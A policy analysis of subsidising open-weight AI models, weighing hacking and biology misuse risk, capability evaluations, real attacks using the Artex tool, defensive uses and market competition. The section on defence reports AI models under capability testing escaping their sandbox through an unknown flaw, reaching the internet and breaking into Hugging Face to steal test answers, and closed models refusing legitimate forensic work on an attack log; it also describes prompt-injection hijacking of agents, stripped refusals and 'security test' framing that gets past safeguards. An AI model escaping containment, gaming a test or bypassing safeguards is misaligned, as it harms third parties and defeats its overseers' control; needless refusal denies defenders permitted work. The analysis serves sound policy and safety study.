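Their low estimate for hacking was based on the assumption that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools. That assumption was reasonable in 2024, but it needs checking again now that open models are far more capable.

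### Compared with a closed service

If a subsidy persuades a developer to publish a model that it would otherwise have sold as a service, the published model should be compared with that service. A developer that publishes a model loses the ability to monitor or refuse users and to correct or recall the model.

Some monitoring of open models is still possible. Kapoor and colleagues note that cloud companies know which of their hosted models each customer is using, so a developer could arrange for them to watch for abuse. This would catch careless criminals, but not those who run the model on their own machines.

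Safeguards inside the model are also fragile. People can remove them on purpose, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that users can weaken them by accident while adapting a model, and that standard tests often miss the change.

How much these losses matter depends on how well the closed service would have blocked misuse. Suppose 100 criminals try to use it and its controls stop 70 of them. Publishing the weights would then raise the number who succeed from 30 to 100. If the controls would have stopped only 10, the number would rise from 90 to 100. Nobody has a good estimate of the share that controls stop. Rescorla (2026) thinks it is impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. Less sophisticated users get through too. Lawfare describes an attacker who gave Anthropic's Claude vague, unskilled instructions and let it work out most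 of the technical details.

Hacking is especially hard for developers of closed models to filter out, because attackers and defenders both search programs for flaws. A filter strict enough to stop the attackers will also block some of the defenders.

### Compared with the open models people already have

The comparison changes when strong Chinese models are already free to download. Let m be how useful the best existing open model is to an attacker, c how useful a newly subsidised model would be, and h(x) the harm that attackers do with a model of usefulness x. Attackers will pick the better of the two models, so the new release adds

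h(max(c, m)) − h(m),

which is zero unless c is greater than m. The sum has to be done separately for each kind of misuse, since a model may be ordinary at hacking but unusually good at biology. A model that is merely cheaper or easier to run can also be more useful.

By this reasoning, Amazon's Ergo probably added little misuse, since it trails Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability, although the two models may compare differently at hacking. A subsidy that produced more models like Ergo would also add little misuse.

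However, advocates usually want more than that. Hedlin hopes to fund American models near the frontier, and the Manhattan Institute accepts that a suitable American model would have to beat the Chinese alternatives. A model that succeeds commercially because it is better will probably also be more useful to attackers. Advocates therefore cannot easily argue both that subsidised models will win users from Chinese ones and that they will add no risk because the Chinese ones exist.

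Making the subsidised model safer only partly prevents misuse, because criminals can use a less protected one. Its safeguards mostly help honest users, for example by resisting hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email or document trick an AI agent into working for an attacker. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested this resistance for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Publicly known attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also withstood more attempts with newly devised attacks than other open models did, but fewer than American closed ones. An open American model as robust as the closed ones would benefit companies that switched to it.

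| Subsidised model | Added misuse | Added safety |
|---|---|---|
| No stronger than existing open models, and no safer | Little | Little |
| No stronger, but safer | Little | Some, for honest users who switch |
| Stronger, with safeguards that users can remove | Possibly a lot | Some, because defenders get a stronger model too |
| Stronger in general, but without the dangerous capability | Little | Potentially the most |

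Even a stronger open model adds risk only until somebody else would have published an equivalent one, but a few months can matter. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix the flaws those models find. Suppose a new closed model is good at exploiting a certain kind of flaw, and companies repair 15 per cent of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. If attackers get an open model with the same ability after six months, 38 per cent of the systems are still vulnerable. If a subsidy cut the lag to two months, 72 per cent would be.

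The baseline set by existing models also shifts as new ones are released. If each developer shows that its model is only 5 per cent more useful to attackers than the last one, after 15 releases attackers have a model about twice as useful, even though no single release looked reckless. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do and not just by how far they lag. The same argument applies to American systems. The baseline could also stop rising. Alibaba has already kept one of its best models private, and if other Chinese developers did the same, a subsidised American model might become the strongest one available to criminals.

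### How well open models hack

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models lag behind closed ones by four to seven months. The estimate rests on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, which range in difficulty from what a data analyst could manage to what takes ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

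The second kind of test is a simulated break-in. The main simulation, "The Last Ones", uses a company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks.

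AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025, so open models seem to have been catching up. It did little to tune the open models for the tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Barry's later estimate of six to seven months makes it unclear whether the gap has stayed narrower.

Kimi K3 is stronger than GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together in July, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The agencies conclude that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once somebody has given it a way in.

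Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into an attack. In a test on 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code, the best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts the model closer to the frontier on some long attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero on Irregular's hardest scenarios. Closed models solved some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since done so too.

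The agencies switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so ordinary customers would find those models less helpful for an attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. GLM-5.2's safeguards were inconsistent. CAISI found it declined most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but never declined to develop exploits when the request had no malicious framing. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models and less often than other Chinese ones.

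Price matters as well as skill. AISI estimated that one long run at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal could afford about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. However, V4-Pro gets less far, and dozens of failed attempts would probably set off alarms in a real company, whereas "The Last Ones" has no alarms or defenders.

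Closed models have improved since July. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better protected network in which AISI had planted no route for the attacker. Both Astra models took control of it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The newer Astra model typically needed 15 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Again the safeguards were off and no human was defending the network, and a configuration mistake by the testers gave the models an easier start. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one could do the same by about mid-2027. A subsidy that worked as Hedlin intends might bring that date forward.

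### A worst-case test before release

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a skilled and well-funded attacker could make the larger one. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model declined unsafe requests, which reveals little when anyone can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed this attacker could spend at least a million dollars on computing power. They produced private versions of the model that almost never refused, and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

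They then compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three Chinese open models. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by an outside non-profit, SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. It fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also did worse than o3 at hacking.

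Under OpenAI's internal threshold, a model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even altered versions of these models did not reach "High" in biology or hacking. Wallace and colleagues say that the release might add only slightly to what open models could do in biology.

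They may have overstated even that small addition, because they did not give the Chinese models the same extra training. But the company was judging its own product, and the result holds only for the methods available in 2025. People will still have the weights when better methods exist, so a developer whose model only just passes such a test has less room for error than the score suggests.

A government would need this kind of test to estimate c, the usefulness of a new model to attackers. But it is expensive for a small developer. A test costing a million dollars would add 5 per cent to the $20 million that Arcee spent on Trinity Large.

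### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The most attractive kind of subsidised model in the table above is strong in general but lacks the dangerous capability. A developer might achieve this by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that an attacker has no hidden knowledge to recover.

The evidence that filtering training data works is mixed. The fairly small models in *Deep Ignorance*, trained without material on biological threats, resisted extensive attempts to teach them that material later. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut back in the same way. After both models were trained in similar ways to stop refusing requests, gpt-oss was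 about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction had made no substantial difference.

The two results are compatible. Halving the biology text is a much weaker measure than removing a subject, and a large model may learn enough from the half that remains. The two OpenAI models also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data. Wallace and colleagues suggest that if having more biology text did not make o4-mini better, an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it.

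Filtering also affects only what a model has learned, so a model that can search the web may be able to look up some of what its developer left out. Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because most users of a general model never need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, whereas a good programmer has to understand security flaws. A government that funded open models could reasonably require filtering for biological threats, but it would need a different safeguard against cyberattacks.

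### Crimes on record

Records of actual crimes are harder to interpret than the laboratory tests of what models can do, because victims and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used or how the attacker ran it.

The best-documented recent case is Artex, an open-source hacking program that a Chinese security engineer released in August 2026. Artex has no model of its own, but connects to one the user chooses and directs it through an attack. The FBI warns that some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). The attackers' systems that investigators examined most often used Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards when the user described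 the work as a security test.

iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that seven arrested members of a South Korean gang are suspected of stealing about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, mostly with Artex. Another group used Artex in an attack that compromised at least 162 customers of the software company ConnectWise.

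These crimes do not show that publishing weights caused the harm. DeepSeek both publishes its models and sells access to them, and it is unclear which the attackers used. If they used its paid service, DeepSeek could have stopped them without changing its policy on weights. Amazon found that some groups stole other people's passwords for AI services and used them to run further attacks at the account holders' expense, so those groups were relying on hosted models. In attacks on three South Korean banks that exposed the data of about 67,000 people, the attacker combined Artex with Claude, whose weights are private.

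Open models could still make such crimes harder to prevent. Lawfare argues that the attacker who relied on Claude could now automate the work just as well with Qwen 3.6, which runs on the user's own machine. If so, closed developers will achieve less by improving their controls, because criminals can switch to open models. Anything published openly is also hard to recall. Artex's developer took it down in October after reports of abuse, but copies and altered versions still circulate.

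There is much less evidence about biological misuse. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they warned against treating this as evidence of safety. They are right, because a rare disaster would not appear in the record until it happened. For the same reason, governments cannot use the record to estimate how likely such a disaster is, so they have to rely on tests.

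### Open models in defence

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first gave the log to leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

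It emerged a few days later that closed models from OpenAI had carried out the attack. According to OpenAI (2026), the company had been testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards reduced. The models used a previously unknown flaw to escape the test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. The investigation relied on an open Chinese model after closed models refused to help.

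Because Hugging Face had the weights, it did not need anybody's approval in the emergency, and the stolen passwords in its log never left its own computers. A hospital or a bank would value keeping sensitive data in-house even when a closed model would not refuse the task.

A third advantage is that users can repair an open model themselves. Suppose a hospital finds that its AI assistant obeys instructions hidden in referral letters. If the hospital has the model's weights, it can retrain the assistant as soon as it has a fix. With a closed model, it must report the problem and wait for the developer to fix it. But the hospital needs staff who can make the repair, and other users of the same model stay vulnerable until they install a fix.

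Companies are also publishing models specifically for defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* mentions Cisco's Antares, a family of open models that search code for flaws. Researchers use open weights to study how models go wrong, which may eventually make closed models safer too.

Hugging Face does not present the incident as an argument against safeguards on closed models, and closed developers can partly remedy the problem. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access to its models. If Hugging Face had joined an equivalent programme before the incident, it might not have needed GLM-5.2. However, the developer decides who is admitted, small organisations may not think to apply until they are under attack, and defenders still have to send their data to someone else's computers.

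A subsidy should also be credited only with the defensive benefits it adds. Hugging Face already had a good enough model without an American subsidy. A subsidised model would have helped only if it had done the job better, or if Hugging Face had been unwilling to run a Chinese one. For organisations that are unwilling to run Chinese models, such as some government contractors, even a subsidised model no stronger than GLM-5.2 could be valuable, and it would give attackers almost nothing new.

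It is uncertain whether a stronger open model would help defenders more than attackers. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week but a hospital cannot. Kapoor and colleagues thought that AI would favour defenders in hacking because defenders can quickly analyse signals from across their own systems. All three could be right about different organisations, since a large cloud company can use a new model on the day it appears, while a small clinic may not have installed last year's updates.

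Defenders look worse off in biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years even in the best case. In a statement published by Anthropic, he disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and proposes to settle the matter by testing models before release.

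### Testing, and who should qualify

Many technology companies regard broad limits on open models as premature. In a July 2026 letter, they argue that closed models are not inherently safe either. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a related worry from critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

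The Hugging Face incident supports the companies' point about closed models, and the limited record of harm from downloaded weights supports their caution about bans. But a US agency's 2024 finding that there was too little evidence is out of date for hacking, because open models can now complete attacks that no model could then. A lack of grounds for a ban is also not a reason to offer subsidies or legal protection.

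Amodei also opposes a ban. He points out that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals, since they seldom operate as legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, covering hacking, biology and whether the model pursues aims its developer did not intend. He welcomes proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part. His company, Anthropic, sells closed models, so it could gain from rules that slowed open competitors, although its own models would face the same tests.

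Özcan and colleagues go further and want developers to publish a capable model only when they have credible evidence that its risks can be managed, with the degree of openness depending on the level of risk. They complain that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Under their proposal, a developer has to show that release is safe, whereas under a simple testing rule the government might have to show that it is unsafe. When the evidence is unclear, the developer would therefore have to keep the weights private under their proposal but could probably release them under a testing rule.

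None of these positions is mainly about subsidies, but each has implications for who should receive one.

| Position | Who could qualify for a subsidy | Who could qualify for a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Broad limits are premature | Any developer with a sufficiently open licence | The same developers |
| Mandatory tests for capable models | Developers that had passed the tests, and those with models too weak to need them | Open and closed developers, on the same terms |
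| Release only after demonstrated safety | Developers that had shown their model's risks were manageable | The same developers, while their evidence stood up |

A government can attach conditions to its subsidies before the argument over open models is fully settled. It can demand more from developers that want subsidies than from those that only want to avoid regulation. If the White House leaves open models out of its reviews, it would make little sense for another agency to pay for releases that nobody had reviewed.

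One practical rule, based on the marginal-risk comparison, would have independent testers measure what a model can do with its refusals removed and compare it, in each dangerous field, with the best open model already available. A model clearly weaker in every field would qualify without further conditions. A model stronger in biology would not qualify unless its developer had removed that capability, for instance by filtering its training data. Testers would also need a fixed upper limit, because otherwise a long series of small increases in capability could pass.

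To limit the risk of hacking, the government could subsidise developers that delay publishing their weights. A developer would first offer its model to hospitals, software companies and other defenders through a closed service, and would receive the subsidy only if it published the weights some months later. Defenders would still have time to prepare, and the public would still get the model. However, a Chinese developer might publish an equally good model during the delay. The American release would then add little risk, but also less of the competition that advocates want from the subsidy.

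## Effects on competition

The fifth premise is that more openness would strengthen competition. Published weights affect competition differently in each of at least four AI markets: training models, hosting them (running them for paying customers), building applications on them, and supplying the chips and cloud computing that the other three need.

### Hosting and applications

Open-weight models affect competition most clearly in hosting. If the licence allows it, any company with enough computers can sell access to a published model. The Manhattan Institute names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks as hosts, and argues that competition between them pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Hosts of the same model can compete only on price, speed and service.

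Suppose a developer spends $100 million training an open-weight model that costs 50 cents per million tokens to run. If it expects to sell 200 trillion tokens, it must charge $1 per million to recover the training cost. A rival host that paid nothing for training can charge 55 cents. The developer has to match that price or lose its customers, and either way it recovers little of the $100 million. Customers pay less, but the developer needs some other reason to publish the weights.

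Application builders gain from open weights because they can change hosts without changing models, or run the model themselves, and nobody can withdraw the version they have. Uren reports that Airbnb told congressional investigators that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" by comparison. Even companies that stay with a closed service may pay less. If an open model costs $1 and the closed one is worth $3 more to a customer, the closed developer can't charge that customer more than $4.

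Free models also make it cheaper to start a company, but a start-up still has to find customers. Atkinson points out that Google builds its Gemini models into its office software and pays Samsung to install Gemini on phones, while Microsoft puts its Copilot assistant into Windows.

The open Chinese model on which Cursor built its coding tool helped the start-up find customers and grow. But in August 2026 SpaceX, which trains its own Grok models, completed a deal to buy Cursor at an implied value of $60 billion, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

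### Training and chips

A new developer can avoid the most expensive stage of training by starting from somebody else's weights. Hugging Face lists 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, 2.6 times as many as from Meta's models, according to the Manhattan Institute.

Most of these derivatives probably do not compete seriously with Qwen. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a 2025 analysis of 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads, describes a new layer of developers who adapt other people's models. Many of them quantise models, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory. This work is useful, but developers who adapt Qwen still depend on Alibaba for the next version. The Manhattan Institute notes that even some of the largest American open releases of 2026 build on Chinese models.

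*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of competition. Using data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, it found that the number of developers and hosts grew rapidly, driven by open-source entrants. The leading models and developers also changed often. Open models were already common in this market, so the study can't show how much less competition there would have been without them.

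Shepard (2026) notes that open models could also increase chip sales by spreading AI around the world. The size of this effect is uncertain. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a model priced 10 per cent lower had only about 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. But this compares models with each other. If all models became cheaper, companies might find new uses for them.

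Higher chip sales do not necessarily mean more competition between chip makers, but open weights may help a little because a chip maker can adapt a published model to its own hardware without permission. Nobel and colleagues mention that Google announced support for Hugging Face's open models on its own chips, giving developers an alternative to Nvidia's. However, many developers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software, which makes switching hard.

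### Prices and market shares

In 2025 most customers still paid for closed models. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter from May to September and found that closed models handled close to 80 per cent of the tokens and took nearly 96 per cent of the revenue, according to MIT Sloan. This implies that a closed token cost about six times as much as an open one on average (96/80 divided by 4/20). Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 90 per cent less than closed ones of the same intelligence.

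Open models have since gained a lot of ground on OpenRouter. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz) gives the figure for June 2026.

| Date | What it measures | Share of tokens | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | Open models | About 20% | MIT Sloan |
| April 2026 | Models from Chinese developers | More than 45% | Manhattan Institute |
| June 2026 | Open models, among those identified as open or closed | 69% | Tunguz |
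| August 2026 | Open models, in requests from the United States | 60% | Uren |

The direction of change is more reliable than the exact shares. OpenRouter handled only about 1 per cent of spending on running AI models in 2025, and Nagle says its users are unusually willing to use open models. But its data also exclude companies that run open models on their own machines.

Open models could process most tokens and still earn a minority of the revenue. If they handled 60 per cent of tokens and closed models still cost six times as much per token, closed developers would receive 80 per cent of the money. *State of AI* found that customers kept paying for closed models for their more valuable work and used open ones for large volumes of less valuable work.

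The price gap depends on which models one compares. Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.2, by then an older closed model, while DeepSeek's V4 Flash was about 90 per cent cheaper. Uren mentions American models that cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones. The best open models are probably losing some of their price advantage because they are large and expensive to run.

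A cheaper model can increase competition even if it is weaker. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Suppose an attempt costs $1 with Ergo and $10 with Opus. A company that tried Ergo first and sent only the failed tasks to Opus would spend an average of $4.50 per task, and should complete at least as many tasks as with Opus alone. This works only if the company can tell automatically when Ergo has failed, which is easier for code than for legal advice.

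Ramaswamy and Perault cite an estimate that switching from closed models to open ones would have cut average prices by more than 70 per cent in 2025 and saved customers $25 billion. But those customers had not switched, even when a cheaper open model scored equally well. Some may have been unaware of it, and others may have valued reliability or been deterred by switching costs. Since good open models were already available, subsidising more of them would not by itself have saved this money.

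### Why a company gives a model away

Companies often give one product away to sell another or to weaken a rival. Atkinson gives several examples from ordinary software. IBM put a billion dollars into Linux, a free operating system, to challenge Microsoft, and Google used Android to compete with Apple. Google also gives away TensorFlow, software for building AI models, which works especially well on Google's chips.

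A customer might pay $10 for a task, with $6 going to a closed developer and $4 to a cloud company that runs the model. If the cloud company publishes an equally good model, it can charge the customer $7 for computing. The customer saves $3, the cloud company earns $3 more, and the closed developer loses its $6. But other cloud companies can host the same model and may push the price back down. A supplier with fewer competitors, such as Nvidia, can keep more of the gain.

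China may have a similar reason to favour open models. Luong argues that open models spread AI cheaply through Chinese factories, robots and logistics networks. The resulting real-world data could give Chinese companies advantages that American developers would struggle to copy.

A company's motives for publishing a free model matter when a government is deciding whom to subsidise, even though they don't affect how useful the model is to a start-up. A cloud or chip company that profits from open models may publish them without public money. A subsidy would also strengthen the company in its main business, where competition may already be weak, and the company may stop publishing once its rival is no longer a threat. Public money probably achieves more when it goes to a developer such as Ai2 or Arcee, which has no cloud or chip business to promote.

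### The July 2026 letter

Many companies that profit from open models signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July 2026. The first signatories were Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). The letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Willison credits Microsoft with organising it.

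NVIDIA and the letter's other signatories argue that open weights create competition among model developers and in chips, cloud computing and applications, and protect customers from being locked in to one supplier. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions", give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They do not ask for a liability shield or for payments to developers that publish weights.

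| Some of the signatories | What they gain from open models |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel | More customers for chips |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Google, CoreWeave | More customers for cloud computing |
| Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten | Models to host without paying to train them |
| DoorDash, Uber, Zoom | Cheaper models and more choice of supplier |
| Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI, Reflection | Freedom to publish their own models |
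| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Lower costs for the start-ups they fund |

Some signatories profit from closed models too. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

The leading closed developers have the opposite interest. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth nearly $1 trillion in July and were preparing to go public. Cheap open models threaten the profits that investors expect, so restricting those models would help both companies. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did so later, while Anthropic was still not on the list in August. Anthropic's chief executive opposes a ban but wants mandatory tests.

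These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they do not make the claims false. DoorDash would gain little from defending open models if they didn't help customers, so the signatures of companies that buy AI are some evidence that they do, though not that open models need a subsidy.

### Who controls the computing power

Atkinson, like Nobel and colleagues, objects that publishing weights leaves the scarcest resources with the same companies. Atkinson cites estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 63 per cent of the cloud market and that Nvidia had about 65 per cent of the market for data-centre AI chips in early 2024. Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $191 million to train. The largest companies also have private data, such as Google's YouTube, and can offer leading researchers tens of millions of dollars. Atkinson concludes that openness is unlikely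 to change who holds power in AI. Nobel and colleagues agree that open weights achieve little if a handful of firms control computing.

Supporters of open-weight models reply that most companies do not need to train a large model. Running or adapting an existing one takes far less computing power, which they can rent from many hosts. Developers can also enter the market without the best resources. Arcee trained Trinity Large for about $20 million, and Chinese developers are only months behind the leaders despite American restrictions on their access to chips.

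Atkinson supports his argument with stock-market values, such as Microsoft's, which rose from $1.7 trillion in late 2022 to $3.66 trillion in November 2025. These values reflect everything a company does, and the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic shows that newcomers can still become very large. But both grew using closed models and money from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which fits Atkinson's view.

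Open weights can therefore increase competition in hosting and applications while doing little to increase it in chips. A government concerned about competition in chips and cloud computing has more direct remedies. Nobel and colleagues discuss making dominant suppliers offer fair terms to competitors, requiring common technical standards, and blocking mergers. They add that closed models can also support competition if outside developers can freely build on them.

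### Chinese models in the American market

Much of the competition that open models bring to the United States comes from China. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads and American ones for 36.5 per cent, according to the Manhattan Institute. Chinese models also tend to have more permissive licences. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81 per cent of Chinese ones carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29 per cent of American ones.

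On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. Over seven months they had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The report concludes that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open model competes on both price and performance.

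The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China think that China is using low prices to make other countries dependent on its AI models. Their 2026 report describes Chinese developers that run at a heavy loss, supported by state investment funds and subsidised computing. Some of these developers' newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The chairs compare the strategy with the spread of cheap equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

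Selling at a loss to drive out competitors and then raising prices works poorly with published weights, because customers can keep using the version they have and other hosts can keep selling it. But if low Chinese prices prevented an American open developer from growing, customers who later needed a newer open model would have to accept Chinese terms or move to a closed service, and replacing a model can take months.

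The report makes 12 recommendations, including:

- a national initiative to build American open-weight models
- a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and in work on federal contracts
- the removal of Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- a rule against buying them with federal cybersecurity grants

The first would add competition and the other three would reduce it. In a July letter quoted by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairs acknowledged that Chinese models offer companies "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers". If the bans came first, contractors that could not find a good enough American open model would have to use closed ones, whose developers could then charge more. Ergo gives contractors one more choice, although it trails the best Chinese models.

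Cursor has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of the political risk, according to Mint. Phasing them out is easier for Cursor, whose new owner trains its own models, than for an independent start-up.

Uren supports the proposed American initiative but finds the report vague about specific security risks. DoorDash already treats a model's outputs as untrusted and checks the model's files for tampering. If American open models were available at a similar price, the government could limit the use of Chinese ones in sensitive systems with much less harm to competition.

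### Competition and spending on safety

More competition could make AI safer by letting customers switch to safer models. A bank that worries about its AI agents being hijacked can choose the model that best resists hijacking, and developers that want the bank's business will have to improve. Nobel and colleagues report a similar argument from critics of market concentration, who say that dominant firms face less pressure to invest in safety. Defenders of concentration reply that regulators can monitor a few large firms more easily.

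Competition can also leave less money for safety. Atkinson thinks racing to be first and grow quickly creates a culture incompatible with responsible development, and that open developers share this culture because they measure themselves against commercial rivals.

Suppose a developer sells its service at $10 a unit, and each unit costs $4 to supply. A $100 million safety programme would attract buyers for another 25 million units. At a profit of $6 each, these would earn $150 million, so the programme is worthwhile. If cheap open models force the price down to $7, the extra units earn only $75 million and the developer cancels the programme. But if buyers can now switch more easily, the same programme might attract 50 million extra units, which would earn $150 million, and the developer would keep it.

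The effect on developers' safety spending depends on whether competition reduces profit per sale faster than it increases the number of buyers a safer product attracts. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is happening, because developers seldom publish their safety budgets.

Buyers will mostly pay for safety that protects them. A travel agency wants a chatbot that doesn't invent refund rules, but it gains almost nothing if the model also refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital. Some buyers want fewer safeguards. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because closed models had blocked its legitimate security work, and criminals using Artex apparently liked how little their models refused. Competition pushes developers to give buyers what they want, so it is more likely to improve reliability and resistance to hijacking than to prevent misuse.

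Hosts have even less reason to pay for safety training. If one host retrains an open model to be safer and publishes the result, its rivals can sell that version without sharing the cost. The host could keep its version private or add a filter, but customers who disliked the filter could buy the original model elsewhere.

Safety rules that apply to every developer would make careful companies less likely to lose business to those that skip safety tests. Safety conditions attached to a subsidy bind only the developers who accept it, so a subsidy for near-frontier models would work better alongside mandatory tests.

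### Paying for the next model

Cheap open models might also make it less profitable to train the next strong model. Closed developers earn money from API fees, subscriptions and charges for customising models, as *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* explains. The money for training an existing model has already been spent, so a developer may keep selling that model at a low price, but it will not train another unless it expects to recover the cost.

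Competition from open-weight models can reduce the reward for training a new model, but it can also increase it by making the old model less profitable. For example, a new model might cost $800 million to train and earn $200 million a month until someone publishes an equivalent, then $20 million a month. The developer compares its profit over 12 months with what it would earn by keeping its old model.

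| | Old model's monthly profit | Gain from training the new model | Trains it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open competitors | $150 million | $600 million | No |
| Open equivalent after 6 months | $20 million | $1,080 million | Yes |
| Open equivalent after 4 months | $20 million | $720 million | No |

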